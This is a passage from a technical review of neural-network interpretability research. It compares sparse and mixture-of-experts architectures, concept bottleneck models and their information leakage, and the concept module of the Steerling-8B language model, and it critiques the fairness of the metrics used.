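The last two columns are calculated from the models' published layouts, assuming that tokens are spread evenly over experts. Sparser routing means more candidate experts and noisier scores, so picking the best-scoring expert would by itself make scores rise with sparsity, as the paper found. This selection effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap at $k=1$, which appears across many concepts and pairs of models. But the trend with routing sparsity is weak evidence until someone repeats the comparison with the best expert chosen on separate data.

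### What a fair comparison has to match

To attribute a difference in these scores to the architecture, researchers need to match or vary at least the following:

- Training loss. A weaker model may look simple because it has learned less. SoLU without its normalisation step had this problem. The chess models have similar losses, but differences of 0.002 or 0.003 could still matter where the scores are close.
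- Width. An MoE model and a dense one cannot have both the same number of active units and the same total number. Two dense baselines are therefore necessary, one for each.
- Units searched. The researchers should search equally large samples from both models, or score units chosen at random.
- Layer. Each model needs the same opportunity to show its best layer, with the choice made on separate data. In the chess experiments, layer 6 was the best layer of a dense model, which may have put the MoE models at a slight disadvantage.
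- Probe data and penalty. Both models should face the same tokens with the same balance of classes, and the penalty should suit the scale of each model's activations.
- Random seeds. Several training runs of each architecture would show how much scores vary by chance. The chess table gives one score per model, so the difference of 0.004 in coverage between Switch and MoE-X may be noise.

### Automated descriptions in the Sparse Transformer

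Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, come closer to these conditions. They trained 35 small transformers on short children's stories, varying the width of the feedforward layers and the number of units that could be active. All had five layers and used the same random seed and data order. In the main sparse model, each layer had 8,192 feedforward units and kept only the eight largest activations for each token.

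They measure how well an automated description predicts when a unit is active. A language model reads the texts that activate a unit most and describes what the unit responds to. Using only this description, it then classifies 20 new examples, half of which activate the unit. The score is its average accuracy over 100 randomly chosen units, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Feedforward units per layer | Score | 95% interval |
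|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 units active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

A larger pool of units tends to have a higher maximum, and random sampling avoids this bias. Of the two larger dense models, one controls for loss and the other for width. The advantage over the dense model of the same width is 0.199, so sparsity has a clear effect beyond the effect of width. There was only one seed, so the intervals reflect the choice of units and not differences between training runs.

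The test is biased towards strong activations because the researchers sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength. The automated test for MoE-X used equal numbers of examples from ten levels of activation. In that test, on ordinary English text, the small version of MoE-X scored about the same as an SAE on the small GPT-2, and the medium version scored higher. The medium version activates 555 million parameters and the small GPT-2 has 124 million, so size could partly explain the medium version's lead.

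Korznikov and colleagues also tested why narrow dense layers might be polysemantic. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense unit drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse units, which often had unrelated meanings. One dense unit combined sparse units related to parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network compresses a wide, sparse computation into fewer units, though here the researchers imposed the compression.

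### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse as well. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has only a few connections. They trained the models to predict Python code and measured interpretability by the size of the circuit needed for a simple task.

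The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units and channels as possible while keeping the loss below a target, fixing each removed one at its average activation. They then measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, which shows that the model used it.

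Part of the 16-fold difference may come from the counting method. The procedure removes units and channels but not individual connections, and in a dense model nearly every possible connection among the remaining units and channels is nonzero. A dense circuit can therefore have more connections than a sparse one with the same number of parts. More connections make a circuit harder to follow, but many of the dense model's connections might be unnecessary.

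*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

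### Whether the measures agree

Models with some form of sparsity generally score better, but which design is better depends on the measure. SoLU did well in human ratings and badly on chess. Sparse activations greatly improved automated descriptions in the Sparse Transformer, but replacing GELU with ReLU in the dense chess model lowered both coverage and reconstruction scores. The size of MoE-X's improvement over Switch also differs between those two scores. No study has applied all these measures to the same set of models, so some of the variation may come from differences in data, model size and strength of sparsity.

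Researchers also disagree about what to examine. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the feedforward units of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of the computation as SAEs do. Researchers could therefore trace a dense model's circuits through individual units even if few of its units match a named concept. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) conflicts with *The Expert Strikes Back* by placing the single meaning in a token's path through the experts rather than in each expert.

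All these scores are proxies for what a person can do with the model. Gao and colleagues provide a more direct example. One of their circuits determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. From this the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model write too few closing brackets, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it write too many. Both predictions were correct.

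The dilution also caused dense models of similar ability to make the same mistake, so studying the sparse model helped to predict it. The researchers did not test whether people studying a dense model could have found the weakness as easily.

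## Models trained on named concepts

Some designers choose concepts in advance and train particular units to represent them, whereas researchers using sparse architectures must work out afterwards what each unit responds to. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its usual form. The network first predicts labelled concepts, such as wing colour or bone spurs, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

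### Concept accuracy that comes from training

Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and $f$ the part that turns the scores into an answer. Each training example $i$ has an answer $y_i$ and concept labels $c_{i1},\dots,c_{ik}$. Joint training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

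The first term measures errors in the answer and the second measures errors in the concepts. Two alternatives, sequential and independent training, train $g$ on the concepts alone. Sequential training then trains $f$ to predict the answer from the concepts that $g$ predicts, while independent training trains $f$ to predict it from the true concept labels.

Koh and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts and to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes. On the bird task, the models' average concept error was about 3%, compared with 9% for linear probes on a standard network.

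This comparison is weak evidence that the bottleneck makes representations clearer. The concept labels trained every weight in $g$, whereas a probe fits one linear map to frozen activations. A fairer control is a standard network with the same concept loss added. Koh and colleagues trained such networks, which identified birds slightly better than the bottleneck models. These networks' bird predictions did not depend on their concept predictions, so even perfect concept accuracy would not have shown that they used the concepts.

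The bird labels also made high accuracy easier to reach. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so a network that recognises the species can predict all 112 attributes from the species alone. The labels therefore contain at most 200 combinations of attributes, one per species, and the test set adds no new ones.

A bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the concept scores. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted x-ray concepts with the true values, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But concept accuracy did not determine how well such corrections worked. Making $f$ linear reduced their benefit even when the concept predictions stayed the same. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, inserting the true values slightly increased the error, so $f$ had learned to use something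 other than the concepts.

### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information about the answer that the concepts do not contain. Researchers call this leakage. A true label for "this digit is a 4" is 0 or 1, but a predicted score might be 0.02 for a 9 and 0.0001 for a 0. Both scores mean "not a 4", but $f$ can use the difference to tell the digits apart.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concept predictions corresponded to nothing meaningful in the input images. It attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards $g$ for passing on anything that helps with the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They trained a network to recognise 4s and 5s, using images that contained neither digit. They then froze it and trained a second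 network to judge from its two scores whether the digit in each image was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true labels for 4 and 5, which were always 0, would have allowed only guessing, at 50%.

The scores reflect how far each image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so they preserve some of the arrangement of the images. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as projecting the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping part of its structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, and that this component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

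The other main experiment used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. A jointly trained model received labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, the answer depends on the third, so predicting the answer from the two true labels alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data.

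Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the unit often failed to represent it. Removing correlations between concept representations left other kinds of dependence between them. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes fine differences between them, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a lot of information about the images.

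### Measures and remedies since 2025

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the name helps it predict "male". Such leakage does not directly harm accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores that compare predicted concepts with true ones. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage from concept $i$ to the answer is

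$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted concept, $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer. A related score measures how much extra information predicted concepts contain about one another.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four designs once each and applied both scores to them. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number.

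| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Its predictions therefore did not require extra information in the concept scores, but this also means that those scores do not explain its answers.

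CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it misses information that appears only when two scores are combined. The leakage measure in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* avoids this by ranking the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, adding them one by one, and averaging how much better the predicted concepts do than the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that their own information-based measure depended on which classifier estimated the information, a weakness it shares with probes.

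Some remedies give the extra information a separate route. Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable language models describes hybrid bottlenecks, in which unlabelled units also contribute to the answer. One version, CB-LLM, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from those units. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats this kind of bypass as a direct route for leakage, but notes that restricting a model to its bottleneck can badly reduce its accuracy. Stochastic bottlenecks, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on, explicitly represent correlations between concepts. This suits concepts that occur together but does not ensure that each concept's score reflects only that concept.

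### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended the approach to language models, including the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. They first needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model, Mistral Small, describe each chunk with free-form tags. They grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts, and it labelled about 11 billion chunks.

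Mistral also judged the labels. On held-out chunks, it gave the smaller model's labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". On samples of the earlier tags and concepts, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. In a separate blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of each concept's chunks and rated Mistral's names at 3.98 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. These results support the names as descriptions of text, but do not show that Steerling's internal variables have those meanings.

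The concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and the output layer. It splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j.$$

Here $k_i$ is the predicted strength of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is its learned direction. $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding strengths and directions for 101,196 unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Since the output layer is linear, the score for any next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

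The sum is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains after the concepts are subtracted. One could choose arbitrary directions in an ordinary transformer, define the remainder the same way and get an equally exact sum. The division is informative only if the named part is large and its variables represent the concepts they are named after.

Training encourages this in several ways. A concept loss compares the predicted strengths with the labels. Labels apply to whole chunks, so the model combines its predictions $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each token $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

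$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t}).$$

A reconstruction loss trains $\hat u$ to match what the true named concepts leave unexplained, and an independence loss penalises correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$. Training also randomly drops $\varepsilon$ and, for much of the run, often replaces the predicted named concepts with the true ones, which limits leakage.

The module's 33,732 learned directions must overlap because they lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. The module therefore labels concepts in superposition without removing the superposition, although Madsen and colleagues argue that separate learned directions avoid it.

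### Which metrics test something new

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of two kinds, one that predicts text from left to right and one that, like Steerling, fills in masked tokens. They report that all four of their interpretability metrics improved with more computation in both kinds. They then predicted Steerling's scores, once from total computation alone and once from model size and amount of data separately.

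| Metric | Trained for? | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Yes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Yes | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Indirectly | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment, 1–5 (higher is better) | Not directly at first | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

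The smaller models covered about a 30-fold range of computation, and Steerling used nearly 250 times as much as the largest. Its independence loss was better than one prediction and worse than the other, so this result hardly confirms the trend.

Steerling's concept loss, reported as 0.002 after rounding, could reflect good detection or very little. In the test of the labelling model, chunks had about 8 labels each. If Steerling's chunks had the same number, a detector that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Knowing how common each concept is would lower this further. An AUROC for each concept would be more informative, because it does not reward a detector for the thousands of concepts that are absent.

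The independence loss detects only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues had shown that uncorrelated representations can still share information. The loss also depends on the scale of the activations, so halving $\hat u$ would cut it to a quarter without separating the concepts any better.

Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts. If the named concepts add $a$ to the score, the unnamed concepts $b$ and the remainder $r$, the share is

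$$\frac{|a|+|b|}{|a|+|b|+|r|}.$$

The metric pools named and unnamed concepts, so Steerling's score of 0.876 does not measure how much people can read from the names. Opposing contributions can also inflate the score. If the two kinds of concept contribute 10 and −9 and $\varepsilon$ contributes 1, the metric is 0.95, although the concepts supply only half of the total of 2. A model without $\varepsilon$ scores 1 automatically, but leaving it out in a test on a smaller model reduced accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark from about 36% to 31%.

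Concept alignment is the most independent of the four. The researchers find the tokens that each $K_c$ promotes most, and Mistral rates how well they fit the concept's name. No loss in the main training phase directly rewards this match. But when training inserts the true concepts, predicting the text well requires $K_c$ to promote words that are common in chunks labelled $c$. In a smaller model, alignment was near 2.6 when training gradually ended these insertions and 3.7 when they continued half the time. Steerling's score in the table was measured after a later training phase that explicitly taught concept directions to promote typical words. The score was already 3.73 before that phase, so the extra training explains little of it.

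All four metrics require a concept module, so they cannot show that Steerling is more interpretable than an ordinary transformer. Larger models have wider representations, in which the same concepts overlap less. This may partly explain why concept detection and independence improved mainly with model size, while alignment improved mainly with more data.

### Unfamiliar data and concepts that occur together

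Koh and colleagues ran one test on unfamiliar data, in which they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%, with a concept error of about 7%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute such as black wings appeared on many backgrounds during training and was less strongly correlated with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and the kind of shift. The bottleneck models were also trained with attribute labels that the standard network lacked. Adding the concept loss to the standard network would show how much of the gain came from the labels alone.

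This test changed the background but kept each species' attributes together. A stricter test would separate concepts that usually occur together, for example by showing birds with a familiar wing colour and a familiar beak in a new combination. If the beak unit's score depends on the wings instead of the beak, the unit's name is wrong even if its accuracy on ordinary photographs is high.

Steerling's concepts need the same test. Chunks about Pokémon are often also about anime, so a unit named "anime" could achieve a low loss by detecting Pokémon. Held-out text from the same sources, with labels from the same model, would rarely expose the mistake. Researchers could test the unit on articles about Pokémon card prices and on text about anime that doesn't mention Pokémon, using labels that people have checked, since automatic labels can introduce errors. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*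 (2026) makes this point about image models that learn concepts from CLIP's similarity scores, which may not reflect what is in a picture.

### Does building concepts in avoid the search?

Madsen and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the main problems of probing. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and two equally accurate models can arrange their activations differently. With a concept module, researchers know where each named concept is and can calculate its contribution to the output. The list of concepts also stays the same across training runs.

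When a model is trained on named concepts, researchers know where each concept is represented. They don't have to search every layer or risk choosing a unit that scored best among many candidates by luck. In a strict bottleneck, the design also shows that the model uses the concept scores, since they are the only input to its answer. The evidence of use is weaker for Steerling, because information can bypass the named concepts through its unnamed concepts and remainder.

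Early tests of steering showed that a built-in direction does not always work as a control. When the researchers added a concept's own direction to the pretrained model's activations, roughly a third of concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the direction was added. Steering scored somewhat higher than prompting on expressing the requested concepts (1.07 compared with 0.91 out of 2), but much lower on text quality (0.97 compared with 1.59). Further training on steering raised its concept score to 1.25 and its quality score to 1.06.

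The argument does not establish what the variables mean. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a unit named "sports" might also encode gender. The unit's calculated effect on the output would still be correct, but its name would be misleading. Checking for this requires probes for gender and texts in which gender and sport vary separately, which is the kind of search the design was meant to avoid. The unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, also have to be interpreted after training. The module explains only the final step from activations to output, not how Steerling's 32 transformer layers determine whether a concept is present.
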